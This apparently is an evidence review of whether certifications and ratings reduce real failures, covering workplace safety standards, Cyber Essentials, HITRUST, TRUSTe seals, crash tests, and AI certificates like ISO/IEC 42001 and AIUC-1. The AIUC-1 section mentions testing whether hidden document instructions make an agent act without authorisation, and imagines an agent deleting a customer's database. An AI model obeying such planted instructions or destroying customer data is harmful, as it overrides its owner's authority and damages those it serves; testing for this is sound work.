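Forecasts could help measure the benefit of fixing a fault before release. Suppose a developer finds a fault and runs both the original and the repaired model through the same simulated conversations. The forecasts are 50 bad replies per 100,000 for the original and 5 for the repaired model. The developer releases only the repaired model and observes 6 per 100,000. The accurate forecast for the repaired model makes the forecast for the original more believable, so the fix probably prevented about 44 bad replies per 100,000. If the forecast errors were as large as those for GPT-5.4, this approach could detect a tenfold reduction but not a 20% reduction. For mild faults, the developer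 could measure the benefit more precisely by giving each version to a random half of users. If the fault might seriously hurt someone, releasing the unrepaired version would be wrong, and the developer would have to rely on the forecast.

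## Have management-system certificates reduced failures in other industries?

Some management-system certificates seem to have reduced failures. American workplaces certified for health and safety management later had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than expected from similar workplaces. But a larger Danish study found no such improvement. These studies are the closest comparison for ISO/IEC 42001 because it is also a management-system standard.

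The main standard in both countries was OHSAS 18001, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 1999. ISO 45001 succeeded it in 2018. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2021) describes a process much like certification to ISO/IEC 42001, except that the auditor also inspects the workplace.

### The American study

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 to US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on injuries and illnesses at individual workplaces. A company may certify some factories and not others, as AWS did with its AI services, so company-wide injury counts would mix certified and uncertified sites.

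LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), a certifier's interview about an earlier draft of the study, describes the data in more detail. Ten certifiers supplied the name, address and certification date of every American site they had certified, just over 1,300 certificates in all. The Bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers to respond, whether or not they are certified. The comparison used roughly 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. Many of the others were probably left out because the Bureau samples different workplaces each year, and the comparison needed survey data for each site from both before and after certification.

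The researchers paired each certified site with a similar uncertified one and used difference-in-differences to compare how their records changed. They estimate that certification reduced total cases by 20%, and cases in which the injured worker moved to another job or to restricted duties by 24%. The second figure helps to rule out the possibility that certified sites merely began giving injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home, which would have made such cases more common.

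The study found a selection effect as well as a treatment effect, since safer sites were more likely to seek a certificate. In the draft, a site's odds of adopting the standard within two years fell by 21% with each additional injury or illness, so three extra cases would roughly halve them.

Under-reporting could distort these results. David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, cited in testimony to Congress the Bureau's own estimate that its survey collects between 40% and 70% of workplace injuries. This matters little if certified and uncertified sites miss the same share. But if a site with 100 injuries a year records 60 of them before certification and only 48 afterwards, because its managers have become keener to show good figures, injuries will appear to have fallen by 20% when the true number hasn't changed. If certification instead prevents 20 injuries and also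 improves the paperwork, so that the site records 70% of the remaining 80, the recorded count falls only from 60 to 56, which hides most of the benefit. Serious injuries are harder to leave out of the records, so they are a better test, but in the LRQA interview the chair of ISO's committee for the subject called the draft's result for the most severe cases "rather imprecise".

Bureau Veritas, another certifier, says in *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer* (2022) that the certification data came through an association of certifiers. The researchers work at Harvard and Duke, not for the certifiers, but one study of about 300 sites can't support Bureau Veritas' claim that it "eliminates all doubt" about the value of certification.

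### Denmark and Italy

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) uses national registers for 2010 to 2018 to compare 805 Danish workplaces that adopted certified systems with 12,297 that didn't. Two years before certification, the adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower than the others' (rate ratio 0.86, 95% interval 0.76 to 0.98). Three years after certification, it was 15% lower (rate ratio 0.85, 95% interval 0.75 to 0.97).

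The gap had hardly changed. If certification had cut severe accidents by a further 20%, the later ratio would have been about 0.69, below the lower end of the interval. This comparison is slightly oversimplified, because the starting ratio is also uncertain and the American study counted all cases, not just severe ones. But Dyreborg and colleagues also examined all reportable accidents and found no fall in those either.

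The Danish workplaces may have improved while preparing for the audit. If they did so more than two years before it, the starting figure would already include the improvement and the study would have missed it. The researchers accept that they can't distinguish this from self-selection. Records from five or six years before certification would help, because a gap that opened only as the audit approached would suggest preparation.

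Researchers can easily mistake a gap of this kind for an effect. Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, list Denmark's 15% as a reduction due to OHSAS 18001, although the Danish researchers concluded that they had found no support for such an effect.

A widely advertised figure from Italy has the same weakness. Accredia and Inail's *The effectiveness of accredited certifications for occupational health and safety management systems* (2024) reports that certified companies had a 22.6% lower accident rate, and up to 40.9% lower in the chemical sector. Inail is Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents, and Accredia accredits the country's certifiers. Both want more companies to seek certificates. Inail gives financial support to companies that do, and Accredia's president uses the study's foreword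 to call for "gentle nudge" tools to promote certification.

Inail and Accredia had excellent data. They found 25,932 certified companies in the insurer's records for 2017 to 2021, some with OHSAS 18001 and some with ISO 45001, and compared them with uncertified companies in the same region, size class, insurance category and year. This matching doesn't account for some companies being more careful than others. The 22.6% is a gap between certified and uncertified companies in the same years, not a change within companies after certification. In Denmark the same method would have found a gap of about 15%, nearly all of which existed before certification.

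The analysts also made some unusual statistical choices. Where a group of certified companies had no uncertified counterpart, they invented one with identical accident figures, which if anything shrank the gap between certified and uncertified companies. They kept only groups whose ratio of accidents to employees was within 15% of a reference value. This is more worrying, because discarding data based on the outcome can push a result in either direction.

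Studies that don't match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones can find a large gap. *Enhancing OSH Performance*, which used the published reports of 100 large organisations, found 2.29 recordable injuries per million hours at certified organisations, 78% lower than the 10.4 at the rest. But a certified bank and an uncertified mining company would differ by at least that much even if certification had no effect.

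### Ontario's Certificate of Recognition

In Canada's Certificate of Recognition (COR) scheme, an auditor scores a firm's safety management system. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to ...*, matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 similar uncertified ones. They compared how the two groups' injury claim rates changed between 2009 and 2020.

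| Type of injury claim | Change at certified firms relative to others (ratio) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worker lost time from work | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| High-impact injury | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| No lost time | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.08 |

The certified firms' rate of lost-time injuries therefore fell by 28% relative to the others', a larger effect than in the American study. Injuries without lost time didn't fall at all, so the firms may have learned to manage claims better rather than prevent injuries. Sivaraj and colleagues discuss this possibility for Alberta, where certified firms may have found modified work for injured employees, which would have moved their claims into a milder category.

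The Ontario figures don't rule this out. Suppose a firm has 20 claims with lost time and 80 without. If it shifts 28% of the lost-time claims, or between five and six, into the other group, that group grows by 7%. A ratio of 1.07 is inside the interval in the last row of the table. The 20% fall in high-impact injuries is harder to explain this way, since few people with a serious injury can return to light duties the next morning.

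Macpherson and McLeod found the strongest effect in construction, in larger firms and in recently certified firms. They found none in small firms or outside construction, and they caution that the construction result may reflect selection they couldn't measure. Results by industry also differed between provinces. *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates*, from the Canadian research institute IWH, reports that the scheme seemed to work in forestry and in oil and gas in British Columbia, but not in transportation. In Alberta, it seemed to work in transportation but not in the other two. When researchers divide firms into many groups, some will show an effect or lack one by chance.

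Sivaraj and colleagues found a different pattern in a newer Ontario programme, which pays firms rebates on their insurance premiums as they complete safety topics. Among 1,680 participating firms, manufacturers had 19% fewer lost-time injuries than expected from a comparison with matched firms, while construction firms showed no clear improvement. These figures exclude COVID-19 claims. Including those claims raises the overall ratio for the firms that joined earliest from 0.91 to 1.03, which indicates no benefit. Whether the programme appears to work therefore depends partly on whether infections at work are counted as safety failures.

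### When riskier firms apply

In the United States and Denmark, safer workplaces sought certificates, but in Spain less safe workplaces seem to have sought them. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a national survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 held a certificate.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
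|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant, and it makes the certified firms look about twelve times as dangerous. Certification is very unlikely to have caused this. The figures don't adjust for the type of work, and certificates were more common in sectors with more accidents. Firms that do dangerous work have more reason to reassure customers and regulators, so they may be more likely to seek certification, which can make even a useful certificate look harmful.

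Apart from Italy, the main evidence on ISO 45001 itself comes from Korea. Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, compared 652 pairs of manufacturing workplaces, matched on size, whether they had a safety department and whether they held an older Korean certificate. The certified workplaces scored higher on management's commitment to safety (4.36 out of 5, against 4.18) and on workers' participation. They averaged 0.24 injuries, against 0.33 at the others, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

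Joo and Baek suggest that many firms use the certificate as a symbol. That may be right, but their data are also consistent with a real benefit. The gap between 0.24 and 0.33 is 27%, as big as the effects in the United States and Ontario, but the study was too small to distinguish it from chance. Because they had only one survey, they also couldn't tell whether the better practices came before or after the certificate.

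### Quality, pollution and chemical plants

ISO 9001 is a standard for quality management, not safety, but it may reduce injuries slightly. A 2010 study by David Levine and Michael Toffel of nearly 1,000 companies in California found a slight decline in injury rates among those that adopted the standard, according to a summary by Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues. One possible reason is that managers can notice dangerous steps when they write down how a job should be done.

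Riskier companies again seem more likely to seek certification under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a study of 3,152 North American car-parts suppliers in which companies that had to report toxic releases were more likely to get certified. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified plants would therefore make the standard look bad. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), a study of over 3,000 American facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash allowed for each plant's earlier emissions and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

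Responsible Care had a worse result. The American chemical industry's trade association introduced this programme in 1988, and its members promised to follow codes of good environmental and safety practice (Haight, Yorio and colleagues, *Safety Management Systems*, 2014). In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. They found no sign that membership had sped up improvement, and members seemed to be improving more slowly than non-members.

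### Why some schemes did better

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. In the years they studied, members of Responsible Care largely vouched for their own compliance, and a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while doing very little. A plant that wants an ISO 14001 certificate has to satisfy an outside auditor, who can refuse to certify it. This is a plausible reason for the different results, but the two schemes differ in many other ways. Outside audits also clearly aren't enough by themselves, since the Danish workplaces had them too.

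A firm's detailed audit results may matter more than whether it passes. Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’*, a construction industry article, describes an analysis of audit scores in British Columbia, where the pass mark is 80%. Firms that scored between 96% and 100% had clearly different injury rates from those that barely passed. Most of the difference came from six of the audit's 14 elements, including hazard assessment, inspections and training. High scorers may be better-run firms, so the analysis doesn't show that raising a score prevents injuries. It does suggest that a pass-or-fail certificate leaves out information that a customer or insurer could use.

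Firms also need some room to improve. In the newer Ontario programme, firms that had already taken part in an earlier safety scheme showed no significant benefit, while the other firms' lost-time injury rate was 16% lower by the fourth year. This might also explain the Danish result, if the adopters had already made the easy changes. However, the American adopters were safer than their peers to begin with and still improved.

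The benefit of certification may also depend on the type of work. Lo, Pagell and colleagues studied 211 listed American manufacturers in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (2014) and found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were more complex and steps depended more tightly on one another. Formal procedures plausibly help most there because no single manager can see how a change in one step will affect the rest.

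In all these schemes, somebody was already counting the outcome. Employers in Ontario pay for an insurance system that records each claim, so managers there can see injuries rise and have a financial reason to respond. But Responsible Care failed even though its members had to report their toxic emissions to the government, and those reports only allowed people to see that it had failed.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

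The American study suggests that injuries fell under OHSAS 18001 even though, like ISO/IEC 42001, it certified paperwork and set no limit on failures. Some people dismiss ISO/IEC 42001 for that limitation, but it isn't enough reason on its own. The Danish study is just as relevant, so the American result isn't enough reason to expect ISO/IEC 42001 to reduce incidents by a fifth without an explanation of why the Danish result wouldn't apply.

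The workplace studies were possible because injuries are common. About 3.5 million American workers had a job-related injury or illness in 2018, according to *Workplace Safety and Health Recordkeeping* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. If 300 certified sites each had four cases a year, a 20% reduction would remove 240 of the 1,200 cases, while chance alone would typically change the total by about 35. At PwC's assumed rate, 500 companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would have a total of ten AI incidents a year, and a 20% reduction would remove two.

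The law also defines workplace injuries and requires even uncertified employers to record them. An employer may hide some injuries, but the injured person is on the premises and usually knows what happened. When hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the harm happens at the customer's company, not the certified developer's. The applicant may never learn that software was involved. Certification might raise the number of known AI incidents if certified developers set up ways for customers to report them and other developers don't.

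Safety managers also have remedies they know work, such as a guard on a saw or a rail on a scaffold. A management system helps by making sure somebody installs the guard and checks that it stays on. AI developers often lack equally reliable remedies, so a company may follow ISO/IEC 42001 faithfully and still depend on a control that doesn't work.

A fault in a saw injures people at one site, whereas hundreds of companies may build their products on the same supplier's AI model. If the supplier releases a faulty update, certified and uncertified companies could all have incidents in the same week, however well they manage their own work, so 300 certified AI companies could provide much less independent evidence than 300 factories.

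## What do insurance claims say about security certificates?

Organisations that hold Cyber Essentials, a British cybersecurity certificate, are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it, according to data from the scheme's own insurance provider. If certification caused even half of that difference, its effect would be larger than any of the workplace safety schemes appears to have had. But the number of claims behind the figure doesn't appear to be public, and the two groups may differ in how they use their insurance as well as in how often attackers get into their systems.

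Insurers are well placed to study security certificates because they know which organisations they covered, for how long, and which of them claimed. They can use this to calculate claim rates.

Many incidents still never lead to a claim. A firm may not notice an attack, or may think the loss too small to claim for. Assured (2025) cites the British government's observation that policyholders rarely claim even when they are eligible, because of concerns about cost. These missing claims could distort a comparison between certified and uncertified firms if one group claims for a larger share of its incidents than the other.

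### Five controls and two levels

The government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014. Its investigators had looked into attacks on several large organisations and concluded that basic precautions would have stopped them, as Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, recounts for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency behind the scheme. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, lists the five controls that an organisation needs:

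- firewalls that block unnecessary connections from the internet
- secure settings on computers and network devices
- user accounts with only the access that each person needs
- protection against malware and untrusted software
- security updates for known faults

For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself, its board signs off the answers and an outside body reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, someone independent also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The certificate lasts a year.

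NCSC's *Annual Review 2023* (2023) estimates that only 2.45% of applicants fail, so the certificate mostly distinguishes organisations that apply from those that don't. The process can still improve security if applicants fix faults in order to pass. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, told Pye Tait that its Cyber Essentials Plus assessment had revealed problems that the company could then correct.

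The controls do well in technical tests. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reports that researchers in 2015 found the controls completely mitigated 131 of 200 publicly known software vulnerabilities. Pye Tait cites the same research for a figure of 99%, which probably includes partial mitigation. Both results describe organisations that have applied the controls, but a company can pass a self-assessment and still have a forgotten server that nobody has updated for two years.

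### Where the 92% comes from

In October 2024, Clark, the minister for cybersecurity, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government had always believed in the scheme and could "now prove" that it worked. Clark first cited the 92% figure, which Anne W traces to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. The NCSC had published two earlier versions of the figure, the first in its *Annual Review 2022*.

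| Year published | Reduction in claims | Certified organisations' claim rate, if others' is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 (small and medium-sized firms) | 60% | 40 |
| 2023 | 80% | 20 |
| 2024 | 92% | 8 |

The relative claim rate fell by four-fifths in two years. The NCSC reviews the detailed requirements annually, but the five controls stayed the same, so they are unlikely to have become that much more effective so quickly. The insurer may have had too few claims to produce a stable percentage, or it may have changed which firms it compared.

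Pye Tait gives the fullest description of the comparison group for the 80% figure, which is organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. This is much better than a comparison with British businesses in general, since both groups have the same cover. But Pye Tait doesn't explain how organisations without a certificate got the policy, give the number of claims, or mention any adjustment for size or sector. The government may not know the number of claims. When a member of the House of Lords asked how many payouts the scheme's insurance made each year, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport replied that it did not hold the information, because the insurance was a commercial arrangement between certificate holders and IASME, the company that runs the scheme.

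The 92% reduction would be imprecise if it were based on few claims, but still informative. For example, if each group had 5,000 policyholders, and the certified group made two claims while the other made 25, the reduction would be 92%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. Even a 68% reduction would be large, so chance is a smaller concern than whether the two groups are otherwise alike.

Certified and uncertified organisations may have differed in their security before anyone applied for a certificate. For this to explain the whole gap, the uncertified organisations would already have needed about twelve times the claim rate of the others. In Denmark, workplaces that later sought safety certificates had only 14% fewer severe accidents than the rest. Cybersecurity may vary more between firms than workplace safety does, but careful firms choosing to apply seems unlikely to explain all of a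 twelvefold difference.

Free insurance provides another explanation. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a certified organisation can opt in to the cover if it is based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, has certified its whole operation and has a turnover below £20 million. The policy pays up to £25,000. Some of the organisations that Pye Tait interviewed already had a larger policy elsewhere. After an attack they might well claim on that policy instead, without telling the scheme's insurer. An organisation that paid for the same cover without a certificate presumably intended to claim on it if attacked.

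For example, if 1,000 uncertified firms had 100 incidents and claimed for half of them, they would make 50 claims. If 1,000 certified firms had 50 incidents and claimed for 8% of them, they would make four. The certified firms would make 92% fewer claims but have only 50% fewer incidents. A certificate that halved incidents would be well worth having, but the government would be overstating its effect.

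The policy also leaves out some common losses. According to IASME's page, it doesn't cover money stolen through cyber fraud. Kirbys Solicitors, a law firm in Pye Tait's evaluation, thinks criminals are likely to target it because it transfers money for clients. If a criminal tricked Kirbys into sending a client's deposit to the wrong account, the theft itself would not add to the claims.

Organisation size could distort the comparison in either direction. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) reports that about 52% of large British employers and 1.4% of those with fewer than ten staff obtained the certificate in the year to June 2026. Large organisations have more computers and more staff for an attacker to deceive, so a comparison across the whole economy would probably make the certificate look less effective than it is. The turnover limit keeps large certified organisations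 out of the insurer's data. If no such limit applied to the uncertified policyholders, the certificate would look more effective than it is.

With data they already have, IASME and the insurer could partly test whether self-selection explains the gap in claims. In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of users said they first sought the certificate mainly because a government contract required it. Unusual care was therefore not these organisations' main reason for applying. If their claim rate were as low as that of organisations that applied voluntarily, self-selection would be a less likely explanation.

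### What users believe

Pye Tait's own evidence comes mostly from surveys of 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. In the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Confidence is a poor measure of security, though, and the organisations without certificates were about as confident in their understanding. Pye Tait suspected that both groups were overconfident.

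The users also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they were right, certification itself prevented few attacks, even if the controls work well. But people tend to overestimate what they would have done unprompted. About 30% of the smaller certificate holders told the NCSC that they had put the controls in place for the first time, so the scheme seems to have changed practice for a sizeable minority.

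In its one question about incidents, Pye Tait asked 315 users whether they had noticed fewer since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage the risk from suppliers. Of these, 8% had, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't tell. This is weak evidence against the scheme, because a firm that normally has one supplier incident every five years would need decades to notice an improvement.

Large customers can see more than insurers can. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a wealth manager that required 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and then had about 80% fewer incidents. The figure counts incidents instead of claims, and the requirement removes much of the self-selection. But the NCSC mentions no comparison group. If the wealth manager introduced the rule after an unusually bad year, incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

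Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence in the controls. The government could check whether certified organisations report fewer incidents by matching its list of certificate holders with a list of organisations that reported incidents. In December 2025, a minister told Parliament that the government knew which organisations held the certificate but not whether they had reported an incident in the past year. The UK government's *Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey Wave Five* may eventually help, since it follows the same organisations over several years and aims to link their security practices to later incidents. But it covers medium and large businesses and high-income charities, so it leaves out most of the small firms that receive the free insurance.

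### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST is an American organisation that certifies information security. Its *Trust Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of certified "environments" that reported no breach at 99.62% in 2025, up from 99.41% in 2024 and 99.36% in both 2022 and 2023. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, which may be much less than the whole company.

HITRUST's contracts require certificate holders to report breaches. For its most demanding certificate, an outside assessor must also ask about breaches after a year, and HITRUST searches public sources for unreported ones. These checks are sensible, and few certifiers publish anything similar. But a holder that hides or never notices a breach will still count as breach-free unless the breach becomes public.

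HITRUST contrasts its rate with surveys in which 40% or more of organisations had experienced a breach, and infers that assurance like its own materially reduces the chance of one. The difference in scope alone could explain much of the gap. A company with ten separate environments, each with an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year, has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of at least one breach. If many such companies each certified one environment, a survey would find that about 40% of them had a breach that year and the certifier would find a rate of about 5%, even though the certified environments were no more secure than the rest.

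The surveys also count much milder events. In one of them, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, including failed attempts. The average cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £1,600, or £3,550 excluding businesses that reported no cost. These averages imply that about 55% of the affected businesses lost nothing even from their most disruptive breach. Hardly any of those events would lead a certificate holder to report a breach to HITRUST. Another survey that HITRUST cites apparently counts companies that had a data breach at any time, whereas HITRUST's rate covers a single year.

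Breaches also take time to discover. HITRUST cites an IBM figure of 279 days to identify a breach in healthcare, which accounts for about a quarter of HITRUST's certificates. If every breach took that long, an attack in April or later would not be discovered until the following year. A recently certified environment may therefore have no reported breaches only because nobody has found them yet.

HITRUST reports that the breach rate in certified environments fell from 0.59% in 2024 to 0.38% in 2025, but it doesn't give the counts behind these percentages. With 1,000 certified environments, breaches would have fallen from about six to four, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, they would have fallen from 59 to 38, which would be harder to dismiss as chance.

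A more promising comparison uses the US government's public list of healthcare breaches that affected at least 500 people. The law requires healthcare companies to report these breaches whether or not they hold a certificate. The list gained 710 breaches in 2025, and HITRUST found that none of the 50 largest had occurred in an environment it had certified. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the healthcare industry HITRUST certifies. If certification had no effect, there would be a 36% chance of finding no certified environments among the 50 if 2% of the environments at risk of a breach that large were certified, and about a 0.5% chance if 10% were. HITRUST could provide the actual share and check all 710 breaches.

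### ISO 27001, SOC 2 and security ratings

HITRUST can calculate a breach rate because every assessment passes through its own offices. The two best-known security credentials are issued by many separate firms. Certifiers issue certificates against ISO 27001, the international management system standard for information security. Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports, which are audits of a service company's controls under rules set by the American accountants' institute. Calculating a breach rate for either would require gathering client lists from many competing firms and then finding out which clients had been breached.

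Pye Tait's survey suggests that ISO 27001 may not guarantee basic security. It included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of these (about 22) said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, and an organisation can have good reasons to choose other safeguards. Still, a company can have a certified system for managing security risks and lack precautions that the government considers basic. The same could happen under ISO/IEC 42001.

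Security ratings don't require an auditor. A rating firm scans a company's systems over the internet for signs of neglect, such as badly configured servers, and produces a score. Yang Liu, Armin Sarabi and colleagues tested the idea behind these scores in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015). They trained a model on 258 features that an outsider could measure, then checked it against more than 1,000 reported incidents. The model correctly flagged 90% of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't.

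The model does predict incidents, but most of its warnings would still be false alarms if incidents were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 organisations will have an incident. The model flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980. Only about 16% of the flagged organisations go on to have an incident, compared with about 0.2% of the rest. An insurer could use such a large difference to set premiums, but a customer who dropped every flagged supplier would mostly drop suppliers that weren't going to have an incident. The result also doesn't show that raising a score prevents attacks, since a company might fix only the servers that outsiders can see.

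### When the wrong firms apply

Certificate holders can also be riskier than non-holders. TRUSTe sold websites a seal to show visitors that the sites handled personal data responsibly. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared sites that displayed the seal with other popular sites, using test results from SiteAdvisor, a service that checked websites for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. SiteAdvisor judged 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

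Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the customers most eager to buy something are the ones the seller should least want. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because people already trust it, while a site that plans to spam its visitors gains a lot. Careful checks would reject such a site or deter it from applying, but TRUSTe's checks were lax, so these sites could pass.

Certified sites were more likely to be complex commercial ones, which have more opportunities to misbehave, but they still did worse when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. SiteAdvisor's tests didn't directly measure whether a site kept its privacy promises, so some of the sites it marked down may have complied with TRUSTe's rules. Even then, the seal would have misled visitors who took it as a sign that the site was safe. BBBOnline, a competing seal with stricter requirements, did not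 have the same problem, which suggests that TRUSTe's weak checks were to blame rather than seals in general.

### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 has combined a certificate with insurance from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, describes it as more than 50 controls in six areas, including safety, security and reliability. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, he says that an accredited auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent. A test might check whether instructions hidden in a document can make the agent take an action its owner never authorised. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

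ISO/IEC 42001 requires no such product tests. Repeating them every quarter matters because an agent can change whenever its developer switches models. But the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well. He also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The seller decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and a customer may use a different one. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and social harm.

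AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites a critic, Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser considers the closest precedent to be the credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives the company the opposite incentive, because it loses money when a certified agent fails. The rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated, and ordinary certifiers have none in their clients' products.

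The founders' argument is good but incomplete, because an insurer needs to price risk accurately, not necessarily keep it low. If AIUC expected a weak agent to cost it $20,000 in claims and could earn $50,000 from certifying and insuring it, issuing the certificate would still be profitable. The insurer also bears only the losses its policies cover. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will probably demand compensation, but if it wrongly screens out a job applicant who never learns why, nobody files a claim and AIUC loses nothing. The financial incentive should therefore work best for failures that are expensive and easy to trace.

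Claims could show whether the tests predict failures, but this would take time. If AIUC insured 100 agents for a year and received no claims, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about three claims per 100 agents a year, so the certificate could still be excellent or useless. If only certified agents can buy the insurance, AIUC, unlike Cyber Essentials, will also have no uncertified policyholders to compare them with. It could instead check whether agents with worse results in the quarterly tests later cause more claims, though this wouldn't show whether certification prevents failures.

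## Which product ratings and accreditations have been checked against real harm?

Crash-test ratings for cars have the best record of matching real harm. In the United States, drivers of cars with the top rating in a side-impact test were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. Studies comparing hospital accreditation with patient deaths have had mixed results, and comparisons of the FDA's approval routes for medical devices with recalls are easy to misread. Dangerous failures in aircraft software are supposed to be so rare that testers could never observe enough of them to confirm the rate.

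### Crash tests and road deaths

Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme, crash-tests new cars and awards them star ratings. In *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, Lie and Tingvall (2002) studied real collisions between two cars to find out whether the ratings corresponded to injury risk on the road.

Comparing the two cars in a collision is useful because both were in the same crash. Suppose four-star cars collide with two-star cars 1,000 times. In 50 collisions both drivers are badly hurt, in another 50 only the four-star driver is, and in 100 only the two-star driver is. That makes 100 badly hurt drivers in four-star cars and 150 in two-star cars, so the risk of serious injury is a third lower in the four-star cars. Reckless driving can't easily explain the difference, because speeding makes the crash worse for both cars.

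Weight needs a separate adjustment. If a 1,000 kg car hits a 1,500 kg car head-on, the lighter car's speed changes one and a half times as much, which puts its driver in more danger even if both cars are equally well designed. The method also can't remove differences between the drivers, such as age or seat belt use.

Lie and Tingvall found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer for severe and fatal injuries than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no significant difference for minor injuries, and warned that the stars might predict less well for individual models. Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall (2005) found in *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* that the risk of a severe or fatal injury fell by 12% with each star. If the reductions compound, a five-star car has about 32% less risk than a two-star car. They found no correlation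 between stars and the overall risk of injury, partly because the stars don't reflect minor neck injuries.

IIHS, the insurer-funded institute that studied Waymo's crashes, runs its own crash tests in the United States. In its original side test, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV hits the driver's side of the car at 31 mph. Engineers measure how far the side of the car is pushed in and what forces act on two dummies, each the size of a small woman. They then rate the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

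Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared these ratings with driver deaths from 2000 to 2009. Every car in the study had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so the results show what a good rating adds beyond the airbags. The figures in the last column are adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

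| Rating for driver protection | Driver deaths | Deaths per million vehicle-years | Deaths per 100,000 driver's-side crashes | Adjusted risk against "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 4.35 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 6.81 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 12.32 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 17.11 | 347 | – |

Deaths per vehicle-year depend partly on how often a car crashes, so cautious owners could make a bad design look safe. Deaths per crash largely remove that influence, because every driver in the calculation has already crashed. The gap between cars rated good and cars rated poor was about 75% on the first measure and 73% on the second, which suggests that differences in crash frequency didn't cause it.

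Weight explained only a little of the advantage of good-rated cars. Each extra 500 pounds was associated with about 18% lower odds of death, but adjusting for weight and vehicle type reduced the advantage from 76% to 71%. Adjusting for the driver's age and sex hardly changed it. But age and sex are crude proxies for risk-taking, and Teoh and Lund accept that drivers of poor-rated cars may have had more violent crashes.

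Per vehicle-year, occupants of good-rated cars were 68% less likely to die in a crash on their own side of the car, the kind the test imitates, but they were also 65% less likely to die in a rear crash. Teoh and Lund think a stronger passenger compartment helps in all kinds of crashes. That is plausible, but good-rated cars may also have had other safety features or more careful drivers, so the test may account for less than the full 70%.

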